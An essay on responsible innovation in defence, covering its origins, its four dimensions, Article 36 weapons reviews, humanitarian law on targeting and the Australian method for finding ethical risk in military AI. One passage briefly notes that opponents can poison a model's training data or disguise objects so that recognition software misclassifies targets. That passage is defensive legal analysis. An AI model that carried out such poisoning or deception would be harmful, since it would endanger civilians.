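# Responsible innovation in defence: reliable technology and the ethical duties of developers, commanders and operators

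## What responsible innovation means and who takes part in it in defence

Responsible innovation is the practice of steering a technology from research to use by anticipating its effects, questioning one's own aims, including other people and changing course in response. Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) wrote in *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* that, in defence, it helps secure safe, reliable and effective technology and "ensures" that developers, commanders and operators identify, acknowledge and work to mitigate ethical risks. An ethical risk is the chance that developing or using a system wrongs or unjustifiably harms someone, even if the system works as specified.

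The claim is that the equipment will be better and that people will face the moral dangers of what they make and use. Either part could be true without the other. A team could discuss ethics conscientiously for two years and still deliver an unreliable drone, or build an excellent one without ever asking whom an army might use it against. The verbs also differ in strength, since "help secure" is modest while "ensures" allows no exceptions, even for a commander who skips the briefing. Roberson and colleagues stated the claim, but did not test it, in a short reflective article on Athena AI, an Australian aid that warns operators of people and objects they may not attack.

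### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "responsible innovation" comes from civilian research funding. A Dutch programme coined it between 2005 and 2007, and the European Union then made it a theme of Horizon 2020, its research budget up to 2020. Von Schomberg (2013), working at the European Commission, defined it in *A vision of Responsible Research and Innovation* as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society "become mutually responsive to each other" and consider whether the innovation is ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

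"Mutually" means that the obligation applies to both sides. Von Schomberg's example is genetically modified soya, which Monsanto brought to Europe in the mid-1990s as an accomplished fact. Greenpeace had not treated such crops as an environmental concern before they reached the market, and it rejected them outright when the first shipment arrived in Rotterdam. He faulted the company for pushing its product and the campaigners for arriving late with a radical view, and he held that the rest of the industry was harmed by both.

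Social desirability is the more demanding part. Von Schomberg argued that regulators check a product for safety, quality and efficacy, but nobody has the job of asking whether it does any good, and society leaves that question to the market.

Von Schomberg's definition of responsible innovation, built on transparency and "marketable products", fits defence awkwardly. A missile has no market in the usual sense, because the state decides what counts as an improvement, pays for it and uses it, often in secret. Von Schomberg himself wrote that, before modern times, responsibility for an invention meant keeping it in the right hands. When a Portuguese priest offered King John V a flying machine that could carry orders to armies, the king gave him the sole right to perfect it and threatened anyone who copied it with death. In his account, nuclear non-proliferation still follows that logic, and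 national defence programmes still reflect the old pride in doing what others cannot.

He also warned of "policy pull", in which politicians rush a security technology into service after an incident. His example was the airport body scanner, which European authorities took up after an attempted attack on a flight from Amsterdam in late 2009. The European Parliament approved it in 2011 only on conditions, including that passengers could refuse the scan and that the machine stored no images. He thought proper assessment could have produced those conditions much earlier.

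The idea reached defence soon afterwards. The *Responsible Innovation Defence Briefing Note* from NQIT, a British quantum technology project, drew on a workshop held in Oxford in October 2016. The current official British definition, in *Responsible innovation* from UKRI, the main public research funder, is more commercial than von Schomberg's. Its aims include removing barriers to the adoption of new technology as well as avoiding unintended harm. This helps explain the practical half of the double claim, because on this view responsible innovation is supposed to get technology into use.

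### The four dimensions

Most accounts of how to practise responsible innovation go back to Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten, who in 2013 divided the work into anticipation, reflexivity, inclusion and responsiveness. To see how these differ, suppose an army wants a small reconnaissance drone whose software picks out military vehicles and marks them on an operator's screen.

Anticipation means working through plausible outcomes without trying to predict what will happen. The drone team might write a scenario in which a farmer's pickup carries irrigation pipes that look like rocket tubes from above.

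Reflexivity means that people examine their own assumptions and motives. The engineers might notice that they have been scoring the software on how many military vehicles it finds, because the contract pays for that, and have never counted the farm trucks it marks by mistake. Such conversations seldom start by themselves. *Supporting Resources* describes a set of cards, made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, to prompt them in teams building AI for the Ministry of Defence. *Design Concept* (2026), a proposal for getting technology workers to reflect on geopolitics, states that reflexivity alone cannot guarantee a more responsible outcome. It adds that work on responsible innovation rarely deals with geopolitics, which is a strange gap for anyone who wants to apply that work to weapons.

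Inclusion brings in people beyond the design team, such as drone crews, mechanics, a military lawyer and perhaps an aid worker who has driven convoys through areas under surveillance. Defence finds this dimension the hardest. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a binding directive for its staff, requires teams to identify every group a system affects and assess the impact on each. Its examples include civilians and the "targets of military action", but developers will not invite those targets to take part in design. Roberson and colleagues compared their own project with the four dimensions and found the fit particularly strong for the other three; under inclusion, they listed user-centred design. Inclusion should also extend to people who object to the work, such as the quantum physicists who signed "Disarm Quantum", a manifesto that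 rejects any military application of their research. Listening to them might mean not building something.

Responsiveness is the capacity to change course. If trials show the drone marking pipes as rocket tubes, the army might retrain the software, forbid its use over farmland, or cancel the purchase. A project team with a fixed specification and no money for changes can anticipate problems very well and still be unable to respond to them. The British directive, for example, requires staff to take an operational system out of use, pending review, if they find it behaving outside acceptable bounds.

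### How it differs from law, safety engineering and principles

UKRI describes responsible innovation as going beyond ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation. That description is a little grand, and it is easier to see how responsible innovation differs from these four by taking them one at a time.

Responsible innovation requires more than legal compliance. The drone might satisfy every applicable law and still mark vehicles so fast that its operator stops looking at the pictures. People practising responsible innovation should catch this problem. They should also ask whether a lawful system is worth having, a question that lawyers can properly leave aside.

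Safety engineering has a narrower aim than responsible innovation. British defence standards define "safe" as freedom from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, and engineers pursue it by listing hazards and designing them out. Much of that work is also responsible innovation. But a weapon is meant to do harm, so the British directive separates harmful effects from intended military effects. A missile can be safe to store, carry and launch, and can hit the building its crew selected, even if it was wrong to select that building.

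Responsible innovation involves more than a list of AI principles, although people often confuse the two. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025) sets out five principles, covering accountability, bias and harm, explainability, attention to human impact, and reliability with security. The UK Ministry of Defence has five similar ones. A principle describes a quality the system or its use should have, but it does not tell a team what to do when a more explainable model is less accurate. The UK ministry expects that teams will almost always have to balance one principle against another. The Australian department treats lawfulness, principles and risk controls as separate requirements, so meeting one does not excuse failing another.

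Von Schomberg and the UK Ministry of Defence disagree about how far responsible innovation should question an innovation's purpose. Von Schomberg treats the purpose as open to question from the start. The Ministry holds that compliance with its ethics depends on how a system does its task, not on what the task is. It accepts that some concept might be impossible to deliver ethically, but thinks it much more likely that any given concept could pass if teams follow the process. This approach mostly settles the question of purpose, the largest one in responsible innovation, in advance.

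### From research to retirement

Both ministries apply their rules to a system's whole life, the British from "pre-concept" to disposal and the Australian from research to decommissioning. The drone can be followed through the same stages.

A military system may begin in a university, where a group trains software to count lorries in overhead images. These researchers may have no military purpose in mind, but they are developers in the broad sense of anyone who designs, trains, builds, tests or supplies a system. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) point out in *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation* that moral judgement can shift during development, since a device that troubles nobody in a publicly funded laboratory may look different once a defence company acquires it. They therefore want responsible innovation at every step. They also reject the label "dual-use" (having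 both civilian and military uses) as a guide to right and wrong, and judge a technology by its context and purpose instead. Military technology can have a medical purpose, for example, as with a scanner that checks soldiers for brain damage after a blast.

At the design stage, a company or defence laboratory turns the software into a product. Developers choose the training images, the screen layout and the operational design domain, meaning the places, weather, targets and opposition for which they build and test the system. Operators should already be involved at this stage, and the British directive requires teams to involve users in development as well as testing. Leaving such matters until later can cause a project to fail. Von Schomberg cites a Dutch electronic patient record system that cost 300 million euros over 15 years before the senate voted it down in 2011 over privacy questions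 that its builders had addressed too late.

Buying a system involves people other than the developers, commanders and operators named by Roberson and colleagues. Officials write the requirements, compare the bids and sign the contract, lawyers review any new weapon, and ministers may make the decision. The British list of those bound by the directive includes research customers, capability planners, requirements managers and policy makers alongside engineers and end users. Some of these people have more say over whether the drone is built than any developer, commander or operator. Focusing on those three groups is a useful simplification, but a sponsor who demands a system by spring, whatever the trials show, can defeat the efforts of all three.

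During testing, trials units use the drone, as do ordinary crews if the project is well run. When the drone is fielded, the people who know its weaknesses hand it over to the people who will have to operate it despite them. The Australian policy covers this handover by making a named official, the Accountable Officer, answerable at each stage for the capability in its present state. Before handing over to a successor, the officer must document and accept the system's risks, limitations and controls and communicate them to that successor. Britain uses a different post for oversight, the Responsible AI Senior Officer, and each major organisation in the ministry now has one, according to the UK Defence Journal's *MOD publishes report on responsible military AI*.

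Once the drone is in use, the commander is the officer with authority to order or permit its flights and to set their limits, such as where and when it may fly and a ban on strikes based on the software's output alone. The operator runs or supervises the system or acts on its output, and may be a targeting analyst who never touches the aircraft. What commanders and operators learn should reach the developers. A software update then returns the drone to the design stage, often while it is still flying missions, and the British directive requires users to be involved in testing updates and retrained systems as well.

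Retirement gets the least attention, though somebody has to decide what happens to the stored footage and the trained software, and whether another force may have the airframes. When Britain shares or exports an AI system, the senior officer should check, as far as possible, that the recipient's use would fit British policy.

### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

If the drone helps to choose targets, its users come under international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to a war may fight. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, codifies that law's three rules on attacks. Australia and the United Kingdom have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it accepts the core of these rules as customary law.

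The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An object becomes a military objective when it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain it when they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. If doubt remains about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Because status depends on conduct and circumstances, a pickup can change from a lawful target to a protected object within a day while looking the same.

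Proportionality forbids an attack expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. It does not require equal losses on the two sides, and harm to enemy soldiers is not counted. The test depends on the harm and advantage the attacker could reasonably foresee. The protocol does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

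Precautions in attack make the other two rules workable. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose means and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, and give effective warning unless circumstances do not permit it. They must cancel or suspend the attack if the target proves not to be military or the expected harm becomes excessive.

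Roberson and colleagues describe a case that involves all three: an attack on a vehicle driving through a built-up area. Whoever decides has to consider where the weapon will land and what it will do to the vehicle and to the people and buildings nearby, and the answer changes as the vehicle moves. If the vehicle carries enemy ammunition, it remains a military objective throughout. But a strike that may be disproportionate outside a school at closing time may not be two minutes later, on an empty road. Taking precautions could mean waiting those two minutes. Software can estimate the blast and recognise the school, but a person must judge whether the harm would be excessive.

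### Preventing harm and answering for it

Responsibility can be forward-looking, a duty to prevent harm, or backward-looking, which means answering for harm that has happened by explaining it, taking blame or punishment, and making amends. The promise about people in the double claim is forward-looking, because identifying, acknowledging and mitigating a risk all happen before any harm does. Doing these things does not settle who answers for harm that happens anyway.

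In the irrigation pipe example, suppose an engineer records that the drone confuses the pipes with rocket tubes. A procurement official reads the note and accepts the risk, but the note never reaches the commander. An operator then acts on a mark on the screen, and a farmer dies. The engineer did at least part of what was needed to prevent the death, while each of the others can say someone else was responsible.

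Von Schomberg argued that responsibility for modern innovations must be collective. His reasons were that they hardly ever have a single author, and that an ethics of individual intentions cannot cope with harms that arise as side effects of what many people do together. Collective responsibility seems right for preventing harm, since anyone who notices a problem can speak up. It works much less well for deciding who must answer for harm, because when many people share the blame, perhaps none of them will be held to account.

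By contrast, the Australian department requires an identifiable official to be accountable for every outcome and rules out transferring accountability to a technology. Officials remain accountable for their own decisions after they hand the system on. The UK Ministry of Defence says the operator is not solely responsible for a system's behaviour, and it wants named people to be responsible for contributing factors, such as the correctness of training data.

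Even when people are named as responsible, they can fairly answer only for what they could have known and had some power to change. The commander who never received the note about the pipes cannot fairly be blamed for ignoring it, though somebody can be blamed for its not arriving.

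## Why defence gives responsible innovation particular weight

People who build, buy and use a military drone seem to owe more foresight than people who make tractors. The argument has five premises. The harm may be lethal, intended and irreversible. An adversary works to make the system fail. Those most affected cannot consent or take part, and secrecy limits what outsiders can check. The law already requires foresight, and public and allied trust depends on how armed forces behave. All five are roughly true, but some are better reasons than others.

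### Harm on purpose

Defence differs from other industries whose products can kill because it intends some of the deaths. Civilian regulators deal with deaths from cars and medicines, but a car maker can treat every death as a failure and aim for none, while a missile maker has to work out which deaths are failures. Britain's strategic defence review of 2025 included the hope that AI and autonomy would help make the armed forces "ten times more lethal", a phrase that Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, highlighted in *Britain's plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity of the military*.

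Under the British AI directive, teams are to make a system's effects on people, including those the armed forces target, "as positive as possible". Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, found this awkward where harm is intended, and asked whether killing an enemy combatant with AI therefore needs an ethical justification stricter than the law requires. At the design stage it probably should, because a designer's settings apply to everyone any copy of the system observes, while a soldier decides about one person.

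Even so, the premise covers only part of what defence departments buy. An army's payroll system, for example, needs about as much responsible innovation as a civilian one. Sari and Evans point out that software that plans vehicle maintenance is unlikely to engage any rule of the law of armed conflict, while software that nominates targets almost certainly will.

### An enemy, and a public that is absent

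An opponent can attack a recognition system without having access to it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives the example of altering a school bus's appearance so that software mistakes it for a military transport. Opponents can also tamper with a model's training data. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, warn that a model trained on such data may misclassify targets in ways that tests under normal conditions would not reveal.

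Developers of military systems have to anticipate an intelligent enemy as well as bad weather and unfamiliar terrain. Banks also face clever opponents, but a bank sees fraud every day and can refund its customers, while an enemy may save a trick for the first week of a war. This is a good reason for extra care, but unfortunately also for secrecy, because a published list of a drone's blind spots would help anyone who wanted to fool it.

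Secrecy matters more in defence because the people at risk are not there to question the technology. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* argues that when militaries accept more innovation and risk, the harm in war too often falls on innocent civilians, who are the "least able to bear the costs". Like those civilians, a factory's neighbours have not consented to the risk, but they can usually sue, protest or read an inspector's report. A farmer under a foreign drone can do none of this and may never learn what software marked a truck as a target. The duty of care therefore falls on the insiders who develop and use the technology, because outsiders cannot exercise it or easily check that insiders do.

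### What an Article 36 review asks

International law already obliges states to assess the legality of new weapons in advance. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", break the protocol or any other international law that applies to that state. Some governments negotiating the protocol wanted an international body to carry out these reviews. The proposal attracted little support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), and each state was left to review its own weapons.

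According to Buchan, the reviewer, who may be a committee or a single official, first decides whether Article 36 applies. It covers weapons, which are instruments for carrying out attacks; means of warfare, which are other equipment with a direct effect on a force's offensive capability; and methods of warfare, which are ways of using either, such as sending drones in swarms. The reviewer then looks for a rule against that particular kind of weapon, such as the treaty ban on blinding lasers. If there is none, the reviewer applies general rules, including the bans on indiscriminate attacks and unnecessary suffering. The review concerns normal or expected use, so the reviewer need not consider every possible misuse.

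It is often right for a legal review to approve a weapon only for use under certain conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle armed with a machine gun. It distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately otherwise. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which the vehicle is accurate. Reviewers may also demand changes to a weapon before approving it, according to Lawand (2006) in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross.

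Lawyers disagree about what Article 36 requires and which systems it covers. Lawand holds that a state should halt development of a weapon that its reviewers find illegal. Sari and Evans read the article as concerned only with use, so a state may develop and keep such a weapon unless some other rule forbids it. The wording favours their reading, since it refers to a weapon's "employment". Sari and Evans also think that some decision-support systems fall outside the article as lawyers have traditionally understood it. Buchan would include Lavender, an Israeli system that marks suspected members of armed groups as potential targets. People make the final decisions, but Lavender's output feeds directly into targeting.

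Buchan states explicitly that Article 36 does not require anyone to assess a weapon against moral standards or principles of responsible AI. Goussac and Liivoja call legal reviews essential but insufficient, partly because a national procedure cannot settle which uses of AI should be off-limits everywhere. The legal duty is therefore a reason to consider in advance only whether a weapon would be lawful.

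### Which states it binds

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that are parties to the protocol. The United States and Israel are not parties, but both review weapons as a matter of policy. The United States set up its procedure in 1974, three years before the protocol existed, and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty. Its procedure covers only weapons and weapon systems, but government lawyers also review specific operations, according to CCDCOE's *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*.

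Goussac and Liivoja find a second basis for weapons reviews in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, under which states undertake to respect the law and ensure respect for it. Buchan agrees that this obliges a state to check a weapon before fielding it, but considers the duty narrower than Article 36 because it starts later and covers only international humanitarian law.

Most of the states that the treaty obliges to review new weapons probably do not do so. Buchan cites a 2019 article whose author knew of fewer than 20 countries that conduct such reviews. Sanders and Copeland (2020) pointed out in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the states that do conduct them have no standard method.

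### Why reviews come late

In principle, the first legal review of a new weapon takes place at the concept stage, according to Lawand, and further reviews follow as developers build and test prototypes, all before the production contract. A state that buys a finished weapon should complete its own review before signing, and may not rely on the opinion of the seller or another state. Besides meeting a legal duty, early review reduces the risk that a state spends years and money procuring a weapon it cannot lawfully use.

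Roberson and colleagues report that legal reviews typically come late in acquisition. Sari and Evans explain how this happens in Britain. When the Ministry of Defence writes the requirement itself, its lawyers first review the capability at "initial gate", the point at which the ministry commits money to developing it. But companies increasingly develop military AI with private capital and then offer the ministry a product. Anduril, an American defence company, advertises that it does not wait for customers to tell it what they need. Article 36 puts no duty on a company working independently, so the first review may not happen until the ministry considers buying the product. The ministry's reviewing lawyers have no mandate to advise start-ups, many of which have no lawyers of their own.

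By then, a legal problem is expensive to resolve. The ministry can pay for a redesign, accept restrictions that may remove most of the system's military value, or abandon it. Sari and Evans also expect pressure to compromise on legal requirements to grow as a project consumes more money and the forces want it more urgently.

A single legal review of an AI system can also go out of date, because developers keep retraining and updating models in service. Goussac and Liivoja ask when a modification makes a system "new" enough to need another review. Buchan would require one only after a material change. Software that defended a state's own networks would need another review if it could now pursue an enemy on the enemy's networks, but a drone made lighter and more fuel-efficient would not. Australia intends to go further and review autonomous weapons throughout their lives.

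### What an early, repeated review would change

Roberson and colleagues want reviews to begin in early design and to be based on continuing dialogue between defence officials and industry. In a late review of the drone that confuses irrigation pipes with rocket tubes, a lawyer sees a finished product with a good overall accuracy figure, and can approve, restrict or reject it. In an iterative review, the lawyer would ask at the concept stage what the software must tell apart and what evidence would show that it can. Developers would then collect pictures of farm trucks before training the software, while this is still cheap, and would count errors on those trucks separately. After the prototype trials, the lawyer might forbid flights over farmland until the figures improved. The commander would receive that restriction along with the drone, and the lawyer would review any update that changed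 how the software recognised vehicles.

Some legal and ethical checks on new military technology already exist. The Athena AI team wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework and revisits it every six months in light of the software's performance, changes in the law and advice from weapons review experts. The Australian Department of Defence requires its staff to involve departmental lawyers at every formal decision gate for a new weapon. Lawful by Design, an Australian initiative described in *Australian Defence Magazine*, calls for procurement agencies to demand evidence of legal compliance from bidders at the tender stage. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, SIPRI, 2026) similarly recommends that states publish clear expectations for suppliers.

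Involving lawyers early also carries a risk, because a lawyer who has helped to shape a drone for three years may find it hard to reject the result, and Lawand insists that reviewers be impartial. A ministry could have one lawyer advise and another decide, but that takes more people, and Sari and Evans describe the British legal team as already stretched.

### Trust

The UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016) presents Article 36 reviews as an assurance to commanders, soldiers, politicians, the public and allies that British weapons are lawful. JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's AI directive, acknowledges that the ministry's ability to adopt AI depends partly on whether companies and universities trust it to be a responsible steward. Military AI has no international verification regime like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so Goussac and Liivoja regard national reviews as the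 main way for a state to show others that it can use its systems lawfully. They think a state can do this by publishing how, when and against what standards it conducts reviews, while keeping the results secret.

As a moral reason, trust is the weakest of the five. It depends on what people believe about an army's conduct, so an army can keep that trust by hiding its mistakes. Buchan notes that the secrecy of reviews already causes doubts about whether states conduct them rigorously, or at all. Publishing the procedure but no results will mostly reassure people who already trust the ministry.

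### Can anyone innovate weapons responsibly?

One objection is that responsible innovation in defence is a category mistake. Von Schomberg made social desirability part of the definition of responsible innovation, and weapons are made to kill and destroy. Developing a weapon responsibly may be like designing a more humane guillotine, where careful engineering and sincere consultation improve the machine but don't fix what is wrong with it.

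But a society can also want to be defended. People living under missile attack already see air defence as socially desirable. Anyone making this reply has to make it separately for each weapon, because it depends on who will have the system and against whom they expect to use it. A ministry cannot use the reply if it treats the purpose as settled, as the British one mostly does. A pacifist will reject it altogether, though if weapons are going to exist anyway, even a pacifist might prefer that they can recognise a surrendering soldier.

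Schwarz is more worried about the word "responsible" itself. In the essay *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (*Ethics & International Affairs*, September 2026), Schwarz argued that work on responsible military AI centres on legal compliance, although a lawful act may still be unethical. Schwarz sees responsibility as a relation between people, in which those who use force must answer to the people it affects as human beings rather than data points. "Responsible AI" is an "elastic moniker" that politicians can use without explaining it, and an arms programme that adopts it may look legitimate without having changed. Schwarz would rather ask whether present choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, which compliance tests will not show.

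The Athena AI project gives this objection some support. Roberson and colleagues, one of whom worked for the company, report that the reputation it earned through its ethical process "has led to business growth". Good conduct ought to pay, but this means that an ethical process has commercial value for a targeting product regardless of its effect on civilians. Sari and Evans object instead that the language of ethics crowds out the law. They counted almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law in the British directive's section on law and ethics.

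Defenders of responsible innovation can answer that a public promise gives critics something to hold a ministry to, and that dropping the word "responsible" would not stop any weapons. This is a good answer if outsiders can see that the ministry has cancelled, delayed or restricted a system on ethical grounds, which it could disclose without revealing how the system works. If it publishes only principles and procedures, Schwarz's objection stands, because outsiders could not distinguish its process from one that approved everything.

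It is harder to show that inclusion can work in defence. For Athena AI, a former military legal officer wrote the scenarios, and academics, defence scientists and people from industry reviewed them. Philosophers, lawyers and human factors experts joined the workshops. This is a wide range of people by defence standards, but Roberson and colleagues mention no civilians from places where an army might use the system. A critic can say that defence itself makes these civilians hard to include, because planners do not know where the next war will be, secrecy would prevent them from telling residents much, and residents of an enemy country may well want the system to fail. On this view, inclusion is reduced to consulting users and experts, which any competent manufacturer does anyway.

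Developers can consult stand-ins for the civilians a weapon might affect, such as war surgeons, aid workers and people who have lived through air campaigns elsewhere. They know things engineers do not, like how families move at night or what farmers carry, and some could obtain security clearance and examine the real design. Civilians are also legally protected from attack whether or not anyone has consulted them. But the developer chooses the stand-ins, who can supply only knowledge, because nobody can consent on behalf of a stranger in a future war zone. The critic is right about consent, and its absence is a reason to set tighter limits on use when the evidence is doubtful.

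### Two drones with the same software

Suppose a company trains software to find soldiers in aerial video and judge whether they are wounded. It installs the software in two drones. One looks for casualties and sends their positions to medics. The other selects targets and uses the software to avoid attacking the wounded.

Suppose the software examines 1,000 soldiers, 100 of them wounded. It misses five of the wounded and wrongly marks 90 of the other 900 as wounded. With the rescue drone, five casualties must wait for someone else to find them, and medics may make 90 pointless and perhaps dangerous journeys. With the targeting drone, five wounded people become possible targets and 90 able-bodied enemies escape attack. Both the medics and the strike unit will want fewer false marks. But if the developer simply raises the threshold for marking someone as wounded, the software will miss more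 people who are, so the medics will leave more casualties unfound and the strike unit will attack more people it has no right to attack.

The word "wounded" also means something different for each drone. Sari and Evans explain that the law protects a wounded enemy only if that person refrains from hostile acts, which depends on how a reasonable fighter would see the situation. The targeting drone must therefore do more than recognise an injury. The rescue drone does not have to check for hostile acts, because a soldier who fights on with a shattered leg still needs a medic. Enemies would also have different reasons to deceive the two systems. They might fake casualties to lure medics into an ambush, or fake injuries to avoid attack, which would lead the strike unit to distrust real ones. Medics and soldiers who may one day need rescue can help design the rescue drone, but the targeting drone's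 targets have no say in its design.

The case for special weight is therefore much stronger for the targeting drone, even though the code is identical. This fits the argument in *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* that a system's reliability should always be judged for a given task and user. *Operationalising responsible AI in the military domain* likewise calls for assessing responsible use in each context.

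Under Buchan's definitions, the targeting drone needs an Article 36 review, but the rescue drone probably does not, because finding casualties has no direct effect on a force's offensive capability. The company could therefore perfect its software for rescue without a weapons review, then offer it for targeting. That would be a material change, so a state wanting to buy the software would have to review it, but only after it had been trained on images chosen for rescue. Developers who can foresee the targeting use should bring in a weapons lawyer while they are still working on the rescue use. They should also expect Schwarz's objection, because the rescue drone will by then have given the whole programme a good reputation.

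## Ethical risk and how a defence project finds and reduces it

Defence projects already keep registers of safety, legal and reputational risks. Ethical risk is the chance of wronging or unjustifiably harming someone. It overlaps with all three, so a team can easily record it under one of them and overlook the part that category doesn't cover.

Safety engineers define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Managing Inherent Risk* (Braun, Brettin and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to an international guide that limits harm to injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. People can be wronged in other ways. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Devitt, Gan and colleagues, 2021), an Australian technical report, gives the example of personnel software that has access to anonymous staff surveys and demographic records and could work out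 who wrote a critical comment. The software would injure nobody and might be working exactly as designed, but it would expose someone who had spoken frankly because the survey was anonymous.

Legal risk is the chance that a system or its use breaks the law, but a lawful act can still be wrong. In June 2019 President Trump called off a strike on Iran ten minutes before it was due to begin. He said he did so because it would probably have killed about 150 people, which he thought out of proportion to Iran's shooting down an unmanned drone. Devitt and colleagues think the strike would have been lawful. If they are right and Trump's account is true, he called it off for an ethical reason.

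Reputational risk is the chance that people will think worse of a ministry or a company. It can rise while ethical risk falls, as when a ministry publishes its mistakes to correct them. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its staff in JSP 936, its AI directive, that Defence must behave ethically and be seen to do so, but a project team that is short of time may find it easier to appear ethical than to behave ethically.

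### When harm is the purpose

The engineering definition of risk is a poor fit for weapons because it counts every injury as harm and treats less harm as better. Braun and colleagues illustrate this with an air-defence battery stationed among civilians. The battery may cause unintended harm, for example if debris falls on a street or a missile launches without a command. It causes intended harm when its missile destroys an incoming target. The attacker also causes harm if nobody stops the attack.

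Engineers can reduce the unintended harm from a battery defending a city much as they would for a car, but minimising its intended harm in the same way would mean never hitting a target. Braun and colleagues therefore exclude intended effects from risk management and leave them to military decisions and the law of armed conflict. They include the harm an attacker would cause, because without it there would be little reason to accept the battery's own dangers. A planner can then compare the city with and without the battery, but only roughly, because the comparison depends on guesses about what an enemy will do and the battery may itself draw fire or affect escalation.

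This is clearer than a single risk score, but it fits one important case badly. Suppose a crew fires at a soldier without knowing that the soldier has just surrendered. The crew meant to kill the soldier, but Braun and colleagues define intended harm as harm to something that poses a threat, and a soldier who has surrendered poses none. Calling the harm "unintended" is also odd, because the weapon went where the crew aimed it. Much of the ethical risk in targeting comes from people deliberately harming someone they would have spared if they had known more.

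The risk balance also adds up harm across different people. Braun and colleagues argue that engineers may fairly weigh the harm from debris against the attack the battery prevented, because both belong to the same scenario. But the debris may fall on people the battery does not protect, and a favourable total does not show that they are treated fairly. Under the US military safety standard, the procuring authority accepts whatever risk remains after reduction. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the people who bear the risk may not be those who decide about it.

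### The Australian method

The most developed public attempt to give defence teams a procedure for handling ethical risk came out of a workshop in Canberra from 30 July to 1 August 2019. The Australian air force, the defence research centre Trusted Autonomous Systems and the government's Defence Science and Technology Group ran it. The 104 attendees came from 45 organisations, including the International Committee of the Red Cross, BAE Systems, Boeing and Thales.

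Participants posted short ethical propositions on an online platform, attached evidence for or against them, and voted. According to Devitt and colleagues, 56 participants posted 84 propositions and 227 pieces of evidence, and cast 964 votes. The organisers kept a proposition if more than 80% of voters agreed with it, more than 11 people had contributed to it, and it had at least three pieces of evidence with enough combined weight. After consulting defence officials further, they arranged the results as twenty topics under five questions, called "facets".

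| Facet | Question | Topics |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for what the AI does? | Command, education of personnel |
| Governance | How do people keep control of it? | Human factors, transparency, confidence, resilience, scope, effectiveness, integration |
| Trust | What would justify relying on it? | Safety, testing, misuse and other risks, data subjects, authority pathway, supply chain, sovereign capability |
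| Law | How can its use stay within the law? | De-escalation, protected symbols and surrender |
| Traceability | What record is there of its actions? | Accountability, explainability |

The topic "authority pathway" concerns how AI might help a commander decide at the moment of firing. Devitt and colleagues discuss the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a fighter. The ship's computers had correctly shown a civilian signal and a climbing aircraft, but several crew members remembered a military signal and a descent. Software that showed the captain the civilian explanation might have helped, if he had had time to read it. The topic "data subjects" covers the staff survey problem.

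The organisers scored each proposition by subtracting the evidence against it from the evidence for it, so contested propositions scored near zero and dropped out. This is a sensible way to find common ground, but it could miss the worst ethical risks, since soldiers and aid workers may disagree about them. The organisers also left command out of the list of military functions that participants discussed, because it overlapped with the others. They admitted that this was controversial, as there was significant evidence that AI would affect command more than anything else.

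Devitt and colleagues state on the cover of their report that it presents the outcomes of a workshop, not an official position of the Australian Department of Defence, and they recommend further workshops. They also disclose that Devitt ran the company that licensed the voting platform, which the organisers used as a free trial. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) records that Australia had not adopted an ethics framework specifically for defence AI at the time. The rules that now bind Australian defence staff come from the department's later policies.

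### Three tools for a project

The workshop's organisers also produced three tools. The first is a six-part checklist. A team using it describes the military context and explains which decisions the AI will support, how the AI will work with its operators and what will prevent misuse. The team also names the ethical frameworks it is using, employs experts in fields such as military ethics and human factors, and chooses suitable test methods.

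The second tool is the ethical risk matrix, a table with one row for each project activity and columns for the ethical issue, the risk, the actions to take, the timeline, the intended outcome, the person responsible and the current status. Engineers should find it easy to adopt because it looks like any other project register.

The risk column has a serious flaw. Under the instructions, the team estimates the risk "to the project objectives" of not addressing an issue, but not the risk to the people whom the system might wrong. In the completed example, the issue is unjust bias in an algorithm, the risk is "High", and the outcome is lower risk to the project, for example through more "stakeholder buy-in". A team could follow these instructions and still give a low rating to a grave wrong that was unlikely to hurt the project.

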